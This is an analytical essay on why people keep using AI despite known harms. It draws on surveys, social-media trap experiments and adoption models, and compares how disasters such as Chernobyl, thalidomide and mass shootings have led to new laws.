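Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers who used AI rose by 17 points, while trust in its accuracy fell by ten. New users may account for some of the fall in trust, since people who were slow to adopt AI may trust it less. Developers were also responding mainly to errors they had seen rather than to a scandal in the news. Many complained of having to spend time fixing AI code that was almost right.

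In 2026 Stack Overflow announced that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output and called this a huge increase, but it had changed the question. The 87% includes 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify its work and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Only about 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Developers seem to reserve AI for work they can check. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly used it to write code in areas they knew well, and only 20% to deploy or run live systems.

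Known errors may therefore have considerably affected what developers let AI do but barely affected whether they used it. The surveys can't establish this, because developers might have kept AI away from live systems even if no one had heard of it making a mistake. Our World in Data also cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see the survey.

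### Use and concern in late 2026

AI use is still rising at work, though many people still don't use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, and 16% used it daily, up from 10%. A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do, according to US Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December. The Bureau broadened its question in late 2025, so its earlier figures aren't comparable.

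Individual users also seem to do more with AI the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. OpenAI has an interest in publishing good news about its product, but Gallup's finding that daily use has risen is consistent with the report.

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before either teenager died, and was 50% in June 2025. By this measure, the publicity about Setzer's death did not make the country more worried, perhaps because so many people were worried already. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life did show a clear increase between 2025 and 2026, but people were also reading about jobs, electricity prices and much else during that period.

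None of these figures shows how much people would have used chatbots without the scandals, and there is no obvious comparison group. About half of employees and three-quarters of businesses still don't use AI at work, and some may be avoiding it because of what they have heard about its errors and dangers.

### Who did cut back?

Some institutions did restrict AI after a scare or a bad experience. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 over fears about cheating and accuracy, but lifted the block four months later. Samsung banned staff from using such tools that spring after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan also restricted ChatGPT, then built its own system using other companies' models and gave it to about 200,000 employees. More recently, Hicks reports that the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, has barred AI for most coursework.

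These restrictions are easy to reverse once an organisation thinks it can control the risk. A ban may also reveal little about actual use, as in the schools, where students could still open ChatGPT at home or on their phones. A business can enforce a ban more easily on its own computers, but it loses whatever time AI tools would save while its competitors keep using them.

Italy is the case closest to having a proper comparison group. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy problems and the lack of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian software developers with developers in other European countries, where ChatGPT remained available. The Italians' output on the coding site GitHub fell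 by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools that get around internet blocks rose.

The study measured the effect of losing ChatGPT, not of learning that it was harmful. But the Italian authority had publicly called ChatGPT a danger to privacy and to children, and many users seem to have responded by trying to regain access. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after adding privacy notices, a way to opt out of having conversations used for training, and a button for Italian users to confirm that they were over 18 or had a parent's consent.

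## Why do people keep using what they think is harmful?

A person can believe that a product is harmful and still be better off using it. In a simple model of this choice, people weigh the benefit they get from the product, compared with the next best thing they could use, and the cost of abstaining while others use it. That cost might be missing a conversation among friends or falling behind classmates. They use the product if

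private benefit + cost of abstaining > harm they expect for themselves.

Harm to other people generally doesn't affect whether someone uses AI. Some people do act on it, such as those who deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract, but they could switch to Claude, so they gave up little by leaving. Giving up chatbots altogether would mean losing much more, which helps explain why scandals move customers between brands more easily than they shrink a market.

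### A product that everyone uses and nobody wants

Suppose an app gives each person $10 worth of enjoyment a month. People who don't use it lose out by an amount that rises in proportion to the share of other people who do, from nothing when nobody uses it to $30 a month when everybody else does. At first nobody knows of any harm, so everyone joins. Then people learn that the app does each user $25 of harm a month, perhaps by disrupting their sleep.

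Each user is now $15 worse off than if the app did not exist. But anyone who quit alone would be $30 worse off, so everybody stays even after learning about the harm. If people had known from the start, nobody would have joined, because the first user would have lost $15 and there would have been nothing to miss out on by staying off it.

| Harm each user expects | Value of using the app when everyone does | Value of quitting alone | Share who must quit together before the rest want to follow |
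| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | +$10 | −$30 | The rest never follow |
| $25 | −$15 | −$30 | Just over half |
| $35 | −$25 | −$30 | Just over a sixth |
| $45 | −$35 | −$30 | None, since each person quits alone |

If worse news raises the expected harm from $25 to $35, the app still loses no users. But a much smaller group could now start a general exit by leaving together. Known harm can therefore make collective action easier even while the number of users stays the same. Real people differ in how much they enjoy an app and how much they mind being left out, so actual use would fall more gradually than in this example.

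### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this kind of trap among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs, and how much they would need if every other participating student at the university could also deactivate for money. Then they let the student choose for the whole group, to see whether the student would want payment before agreeing to shut down all the participants' accounts, including their own, or would give up money to make it happen.

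A computer would generate a payment, and a student selected for the study who had agreed to deactivate for less would receive the computer's amount. Asking for more than they needed couldn't raise the payment, but it could lose them the offer.

| Average for a four-week break | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the others have an offer to quit too | $39 | $37 |
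| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would lose $55 by quitting alone but gain $24 if everybody quit. The $79 difference is the cost of being off TikTok while everyone else stays on it.

People who had never joined TikTok wanted it gone even more. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of these nonusers would pay something to have it shut down. They also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

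The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people use without caring much who else does, to test whether students just disliked technology companies or wanted their friends to look up from their phones. Students put a large positive value on everyone keeping their map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The number of people who are trapped is less clear. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who refuse to consider deactivating probably like the apps more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The answers also depend on the question. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some people may want a month off together but not want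 the app to disappear for good.

AI could create a similar trap, although people who abstain are more likely to fall behind competitors than to feel lonely. A student who writes essays unaided may get lower marks than classmates who use a chatbot. If all of them use one, nobody gains an advantage, and they may all learn less. But AI, like map apps, is also useful whether or not other people use it. The social media results don't show which of these effects is larger for AI.

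### Habit and poor self-control

With phones, people often don't do what they have decided is best for them, although the choice model assumes they do. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

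Some participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Their habits stayed changed after the payments stopped. They used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

Other participants could set daily limits on their phones, which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People who were already using their phones as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits like these.

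Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control, made worse by habit, accounts for 48 minutes of app use a day, or 31% of the total. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because a person who gives in today wants the apps more tomorrow, and the excess builds up over time. The estimate depends on a model of how habits fade, and the participants were not representative of American adults. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) also reports that the excess varies widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

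Heavy users who learn of a harm may decide they should cut back but still lack a way to do it. Setting a limit in advance can help them, even if no one else quits. But even by this estimate, people with full self-control would still have spent more than two-thirds as much time on these apps, so poor self-control can't be the main reason people used them. It probably matters even less for someone who uses AI to write code at work, though companion chatbots are more like social media in this respect.

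### Do people give up on machines that make mistakes?

Psychology experiments suggest that people will abandon AI soon after it fails. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm work were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

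One AI system's failure can also damage trust in unrelated systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on the use of AI in government. Participants generalised from an AI's failure more broadly than from a human's. For example, if an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, people may doubt an algorithm in a different office, whereas they would blame a clerk's error on that clerk. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group whose members are much alike.

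A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks that humans find difficult. When AI fails at something easy for a person, they lower their opinion of its general ability too far, and may then reject a tool that would have helped them.

If these reactions carried over to the market, chatbots should have lost users after each well-known error. Lawyers and programmers instead used AI more as its mistakes became familiar, probably for several reasons.

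In the forecasting experiments, people could just as easily choose a human. Outside the laboratory, the human alternative may be a lawyer who charges by the hour, or nobody may be available at two in the morning. Convenience can then outweigh considerable distrust. Suppose a chatbot saves its user 20 minutes on each of 99 tasks, then makes a mistake on the hundredth that takes five hours to fix. The user has good reason to trust it less, but has still saved 28 hours overall.

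Regular users also see many successes between failures, while a participant in an experiment has little besides the failure to judge by. Regular users can also check a chatbot's output and edit almost all of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

People do not distrust algorithms from the start, either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had already seen the algorithm perform.

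Generalised blame may affect politics more than sales. Citizens can't take their business elsewhere when a government office uses an algorithm they distrust, but they can demand that officials stop using it. The rush from ChatGPT to Claude is a poor test of whether blame spreads between chatbots, because users were angry about a decision by OpenAI's managers, not an error by the chatbot.

### Supporting AI without trusting it

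Even before ChatGPT's release, Americans supported uses of AI that they did not fully trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022, the month before the release. Respondents rated imaginary systems for driving, surgery, armed drones, police surveillance and moderating social media. The researchers randomly varied how accurate each system was, how independently it worked and who regulated it.

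On a scale from 0 to 100, support for using AI was about five points higher than trust in it. The gap was widest for police surveillance, at 5.9 points, and narrowest for social media moderation, at 4.5. "Paradox" is a strong word for so small a difference. A patient can reasonably agree to an operation without fully trusting the surgeon, if leaving the disease untreated is riskier. The survey asked whether people supported AI's use in these settings, not whether they used it themselves, so it is weak evidence about adoption.

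In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain support for AI. Support seemed to come partly from fear of missing out, optimism about future safeguards, and the beliefs that AI's benefits outweighed its risks and that it was an efficient substitute for people. Openness about how the systems worked did not seem to play a part. But the analysis focused on AI that replaces human moderators on social media, where both support and trust were low. It can't show that any of these beliefs made people use something they distrusted.

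A later experiment came closer to testing the effect of news about a harm. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered study of 2,142 Americans, compared people who read short texts about AI and the environment with a control group that read nothing. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The table shows the effects of this text on scales from −100 to 100.

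| Outcome | Change after the negative text |
| --- | --- |
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | −29 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5 |
| Expected use of chatbots over the next six months | −9 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −4, could be chance |
| Preference for ordinary appliances over AI ones | No clear change |

Beliefs changed far more than anything else. Expected chatbot use also fell. The choice model does not predict this, because one person's chatbot use has almost no effect on the climate that person lives in. Some participants may have been willing to use chatbots less for other people's sake. It is also easy to say you will use them less in a survey a minute after reading a warning, and the researchers did not check later whether anyone actually did.

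The increase in support for regulation is weaker evidence than it looks. It was statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. Support was also already high in the control group, at about 42 points, so fewer people were left to persuade.

A positive text about AI saving energy in buildings made people more interested in AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines, but a negative text did not make them less interested. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that optimism attracts people to AI products and pessimism doesn't deter them. But the negative text mentioned ChatGPT and not appliances, and expected use of chatbots did fall. Participants may have responded only to the product they had just read about.

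### How fast should people adopt AI while they learn about its harms?

Governments often have to decide how quickly to let a technology spread before anyone knows how harmful it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue for gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. In their model, companies don't bear all the damage they cause, so they don't adopt the technology at the rate that is best for society.

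Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about harm arrives with time, whether or not people use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this one assumption so that evidence comes only from use, and reaches a different answer. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before AI is on the market.

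His model has two periods, and a government chooses how much AI people adopt in each. AI brings a benefit but may also do greater harm. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, so full adoption would always reveal it. If no harm is discovered in the first period, the government lowers its estimate of the probability of harm from *p* to *p*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *px*), where *x* is the level of adoption in that period. At half adoption, for example, a 40% probability would fall to 25%.

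Suppose that in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 10 and, if AI is harmful, a harm of 30. With a 40% chance of harm, the expected result for one period is 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −2. A government that could learn nothing would forbid AI. But if it can withdraw AI after discovering harm, it should allow full adoption. It expects to lose 2 in the first period, but has a 60% chance of finding AI harmless and gaining 10 in the second. The expected total is −2 + 0.6 × 10, or 4.

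The answer changes if people can't stop using AI once they have adopted it. The table applies Gans's assumptions to these numbers, counting both periods equally. (Some cut-offs printed in his 2024 draft don't follow from its own equations, so the table uses the equations.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | If people can stop later | If they can't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
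| 30% | Full | Full | 58% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |
| 55% | None | None | None |

When adoption is permanent, a fairly optimistic government should hold back, so that it is stuck with less of the technology if it proves harmful. A slightly pessimistic one should allow some use that it would otherwise forbid, because a first period without apparent harm could justify much more. If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory instead, their work gives the government no reason to speed up adoption, and gives it a reason to wait if adoption is permanent.

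The case for speed depends heavily on people being able to stop. In the $10 app example, everyone kept using the app after learning of the harm, so a government would have needed the power and the will to intervene. AI may be technically easy to switch off but hard to give up once schools and companies have reorganised around it. A period without visible harm can also mislead. Cigarettes take decades to cause cancer, so a government using this rule would have grown more confident that they were safe every year until the deaths began.

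Gans mainly considers harms from which a society can recover, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument does not apply to a first failure so large that society has no later chance to use the lesson.

### Which harms can people avoid by quitting?

Knowing about a harm should reduce use most when people expect to suffer it themselves, can tell which product or task causes it, and have an alternative. Bad medical advice and invented court cases from chatbots fit this description fairly well. Even then, people are likely to stop using the chatbot for the risky task but keep using it for others. People who want to stop but can't may need to set limits for themselves.

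Quitting does little to reduce a harm that falls mostly on other people, such as Grok's fake images or the loss of jobs. Some users will leave on principle, but those who care least about the harm will stay, so it may hardly decrease. Only a rule that binds the company or all of its users can reliably prevent the harm.

Traps also need collective action, even though the users are harming themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest rules against features that make it worse to stay off a platform, such as hiding comments from people without accounts. They also discuss taxes, age limits and voluntary agreements to take breaks together. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, that organises such breaks, so they have a financial interest in that idea. A tax would be harder to design well, because it could help nonusers while hurting people who enjoy the app.

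A rule that covers only one product may leave people stuck using another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they were the only ones to leave, presumably because they expected their friends to move too. Meta's settlement with the American states partly accounts for this problem, because its terms become stricter if rival platforms join in.

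## When has a disaster changed the law?

The three best-known nuclear accidents had different effects on the law. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no treaty. After the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986, governments adopted two binding international conventions within five months. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed internationally only on a non-binding plan. The severity of a disaster therefore doesn't reliably predict the legal response, and political scientists have looked for better predictors.

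### How a disaster becomes a law

The most influential theory comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the American federal government decides what to work on. Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly develop separately. The problem stream consists of whatever people in government regard as problems, and a disaster can add to it suddenly. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists often draft and revise for years before any politician takes an interest. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

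New law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics briefly coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone has to connect the three, usually a person who has promoted a proposal for years and now presents it as the answer to the latest problem. The theory predicts that most laws passed soon after a disaster will be proposals that predate it, and that some will fit it poorly. If nobody has a workable proposal, the window will probably close before anyone can write one.

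This theory is hard to disprove because people tend to identify policy windows afterwards, judging whether the politics were favourable by whether the law passed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses another difficulty, that many policies stay the same for years although many things could change them. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that this happens because a stable group often controls both how people understand an issue and who takes part in decisions about it, so change is rare until that control breaks down. A nuclear accident can break that control by making reactors a question of public safety rather than a technical matter for engineers.

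Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad, since it could include even a policymaker's personal experience. His *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and uses a narrower definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it either causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials and companies have little time to prepare their own account of what happened. Such an event mainly puts a problem on the agenda, and organised groups still have to turn the attention into law.

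The economist Anthony Downs explained why the attention fades in a 1972 essay, much of which appears in a blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). Downs described five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed by a problem, but the public hardly notices it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
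4. They become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually survive.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle when they hurt a minority, when the arrangements behind them benefited a majority or a powerful group, and when they were no longer exciting. Deaths linked to chatbots fit the first two conditions well, since few families have suffered such a death and more than a billion people use AI.

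All three theories imply that campaigners have to act quickly. Kingdon's gives them the strongest reason to write their proposals in advance. Downs's gives them the strongest reason to create an institution while they can, because it may still have a budget and staff after the public loses interest.

### Why Chernobyl led to treaties

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. It admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, two days after the explosion. Fallout spread across much of Europe. No treaty had required the Soviet Union to tell other countries, so governments had an obvious gap in international law to fix.

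They filled it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body to which both Cold War blocs already belonged. On September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion, its members adopted one convention on early warning of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. The negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the IAEA had drawn up after Three Mile Island and published in 1984 and 1985.

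The conventions also required little of governments. They covered what a country should do after an accident, not how it should build or run its reactors. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after the explosion, and even that one let each country decide how to meet its general obligations.

Three Mile Island had caused no comparable dispute between countries. It released very little radiation, and almost all the disruption was in the United States, where about 140,000 people left their homes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and within nine months power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The accident led to no treaty of its own, but others could later copy the guidelines and the institute that came out of it. After Chernobyl,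 seven years later, nuclear companies around the world created a similar association.

Within six months of the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's members agreed on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the safety convention to require countries to upgrade old reactors as well as new ones. Other governments, including the United States, opposed this, and a political declaration was adopted instead in 2015. Most of the fallout had landed in the Pacific, so other countries had suffered little direct harm, and stricter rules would have cost their power companies money.

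National responses to Fukushima varied even more. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Italian voters, who had turned against nuclear power in a referendum after Chernobyl, rejected a plan to return to it. France, Britain and China kept their nuclear programmes. Germany decided to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. It could change course within months partly because in 2002 it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the reactors only in 2010, so after Fukushima it largely returned to the earlier policy.

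### Laws that somebody had already drafted

The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mainly in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, refused to approve it because she doubted the safety evidence, but the manufacturer gave it to many patients in trials. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and Congress passed a new drug law that October.

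Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought it charged too much. His bill was close to failing when the thalidomide story broke. Congress dropped his main proposals on prices and patents but required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and generally to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Kelsey had kept it off the market under a 1938 safety law. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the disaster helped to pass a proposal written for a different problem.

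Most people now regard the 1962 law as a success, but economists have disagreed about how much harm it did. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients overall by keeping useful medicines from them. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

Scientists had also been studying the ozone layer long before the public became alarmed. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

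Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, although AI Impacts lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol as results of that discovery. The convention didn't limit CFCs, but it committed governments to cooperate and gave them a framework for adding limits later. They therefore had a forum and years of negotiating experience when the hole made the problem urgent. The original protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out.

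The table compares these cases with three others. It leaves out events that led to no law, so it can show what helped a law pass quickly but not how often a disaster leads to one.

| Event | What existed beforehand | What governments adopted | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port Arthur shooting, Australia, April 1996 | Recommendations from a national committee in 1990 | National agreement on stricter gun laws | 12 days |
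| Thalidomide story in the US, July 1962 | Kefauver's bill | Drug law | 3 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines | Two conventions | 5 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Bills on oil spill liability since the 1970s | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Health regulations, but no draft treaty | Pandemic agreement | 5 years 4 months |

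In the five faster cases, people had done much of the work before the public became alarmed. That preparation may have sped up the response, or politicians may have cared more about these problems, which would explain both the early work and the quick response.

### The pandemic was not enough

COVID-19 killed at least seven million people by official counts and disrupted life in almost every country. Governments responded to the emergency, and scientists developed vaccines within a year. Preparation for the next pandemic went much less well, even though COVID-19 should have been an ideal warning of worse ones to come. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on preparation over seven to ten years, but Congress provided only a small part of the money.

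Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, almost two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted one in May 2025. Once it takes effect, it will legally bind the countries that ratify it, but it gives the World Health Organization (WHO) no power to enforce it. The United States took no part in the final agreement. The negotiators postponed the hardest issue, how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

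This is close to what Downs would have expected. By the time negotiators reached the expensive parts, most voters wanted to forget the pandemic. An earlier outbreak suggests that the lack of a draft also mattered. WHO members began revising their binding health regulations in 1995 but made slow progress until SARS, a respiratory disease, spread to about 30 countries in 2003. They adopted the new regulations two years later, although SARS killed fewer than 800 people.

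The dispute over where COVID-19 came from made it harder to agree on a response. The obvious lesson is to restrict risky research if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but to pay more attention to farms and wildlife markets if it came from animals. AI Impacts found some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous but no significant change in policy by late 2023. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for some of this research. By then he had endorsed the laboratory theory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disputed.

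### Do five conditions explain the treaties?

Researchers who compared most of these cases for lessons about AI have suggested that an international agreement is more likely after a disaster if a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The table is a rough test of these five conditions.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
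| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little demand for a treaty | Partly | No treaty |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Partly | Binding limits |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak agreement |

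A relevant institution existed for all five disasters, so these cases can't show how much difference one makes. The IAEA plausibly saved months in 1986, because somebody would otherwise have had to persuade Cold War enemies to attend a new conference. But it had the same role after Fukushima, and the WHO was far better known than either the IAEA or the United Nations Environment Programme, which ran the ozone negotiations.

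The ozone case doesn't meet the condition that the cause be clear. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine from CFCs became public about two weeks later. Governments acted on a strong theory and the general threat to the ozone layer. Companies were not fully ready either. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, thought it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them.

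Whether harm crossed borders better explains which disasters led to treaties. Chernobyl and the ozone hole did, while neither nuclear accident that mainly hurt one country led to a treaty of its own. Bhopal, which was outside the comparison, also fits. In December 1984, gas from an American company's pesticide plant in the Indian city killed thousands of people, but no treaty followed quickly. Congress passed an American law on dangerous chemicals in 1986, and a binding international convention on industrial accidents came in 1993, but few countries ratified it. COVID-19 shows that even harm to every country doesn't guarantee quick agreement, since governments disagreed about who should pay and who should get vaccines first.

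Aligned politics fits every case, but perhaps only because it is so hard to judge whether politics were aligned without looking at the result. How readily governments agree also depends on what a treaty requires. The same governments agreed within five months to warn each other about accidents but took eight years to agree on general safety duties. Any prediction that a disaster will lead to a treaty therefore needs to specify what kind of treaty.

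The researchers chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often mention, and they already knew how each one had ended. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so a handful of cases can't show which conditions are necessary. The conditions are a sensible list of obstacles, but they can't be used to calculate the chance of a treaty. They also concern agreements between countries, and thalidomide led to a strong national law without an international agreement.

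### Mass shootings and the party in power

American gun laws provide better statistical evidence because mass shootings happen in many states in different years. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) uses about 25 years of state legislation, including more than 20,000 gun bills, to compare changes in states that had a mass shooting with changes in states that did not. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by about 15%.

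Mass shootings cause well under 1% of American gun deaths. Luca and colleagues estimated that a death in a mass shooting had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide. This fits Birkland's theory, because ordinary homicides are spread over time and rarely make national news.

The effect of mass shootings on state gun laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by at least 75% in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws enacted under Democratic control. Many Republican legislators believed that more people should carry guns for protection, so for them a shooting strengthened the case for a law they already wanted.

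The comparison between states makes it fairly likely that the shootings caused these changes. It is less clear whether they led to additional laws or only sped up laws that would have passed a year or two later anyway. The finding about Democratic legislatures is an average, and some responses were strong. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, Connecticut and New York tightened their laws within four months.

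In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a Senate proposal to require background checks for more gun sales won 54 votes but needed 60. Polls showed that large majorities of Americans supported such checks. Congress passed no major gun safety law until June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Even after a disaster, a proposal that is ready can fail if a minority has the power to block it.

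Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control had since become better organised and would be ready to promote specific policies whenever a shooting made the news. Their opponents had organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

In Australia, by contrast, the federal and state governments agreed on much stricter gun laws 12 days after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. A shooting can give politicians a reason to act, but they decide how to respond. Although conservatives led the federal government there too, the prime minister, John Howard, wanted restrictions, and Australia's gun lobby was much weaker than America's.

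### Who gained from Chernobyl?

Interest groups, like politicians, can use a disaster to get what they already wanted. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue that coal, oil and gas interests used the fear of Chernobyl against nuclear power, their competitor. They counted operating reactors in 34 countries that have built a nuclear plant. After 1986, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, depending on the statistical model. In democracies, which had most of the reactors, the drop was 0.7 to 1.2.

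These figures probably exaggerate the accident's effect. Reactors take many years to plan and build, so whether one opened in the late 1980s mostly depended on decisions made before Chernobyl. American power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors even before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand had slowed and construction costs had risen sharply. Oil prices also roughly halved in early 1986, just before the accident. The comparison is mainly between the years before and after Chernobyl, so it can't separate the accident's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as one of several reasons for the industry's troubles.

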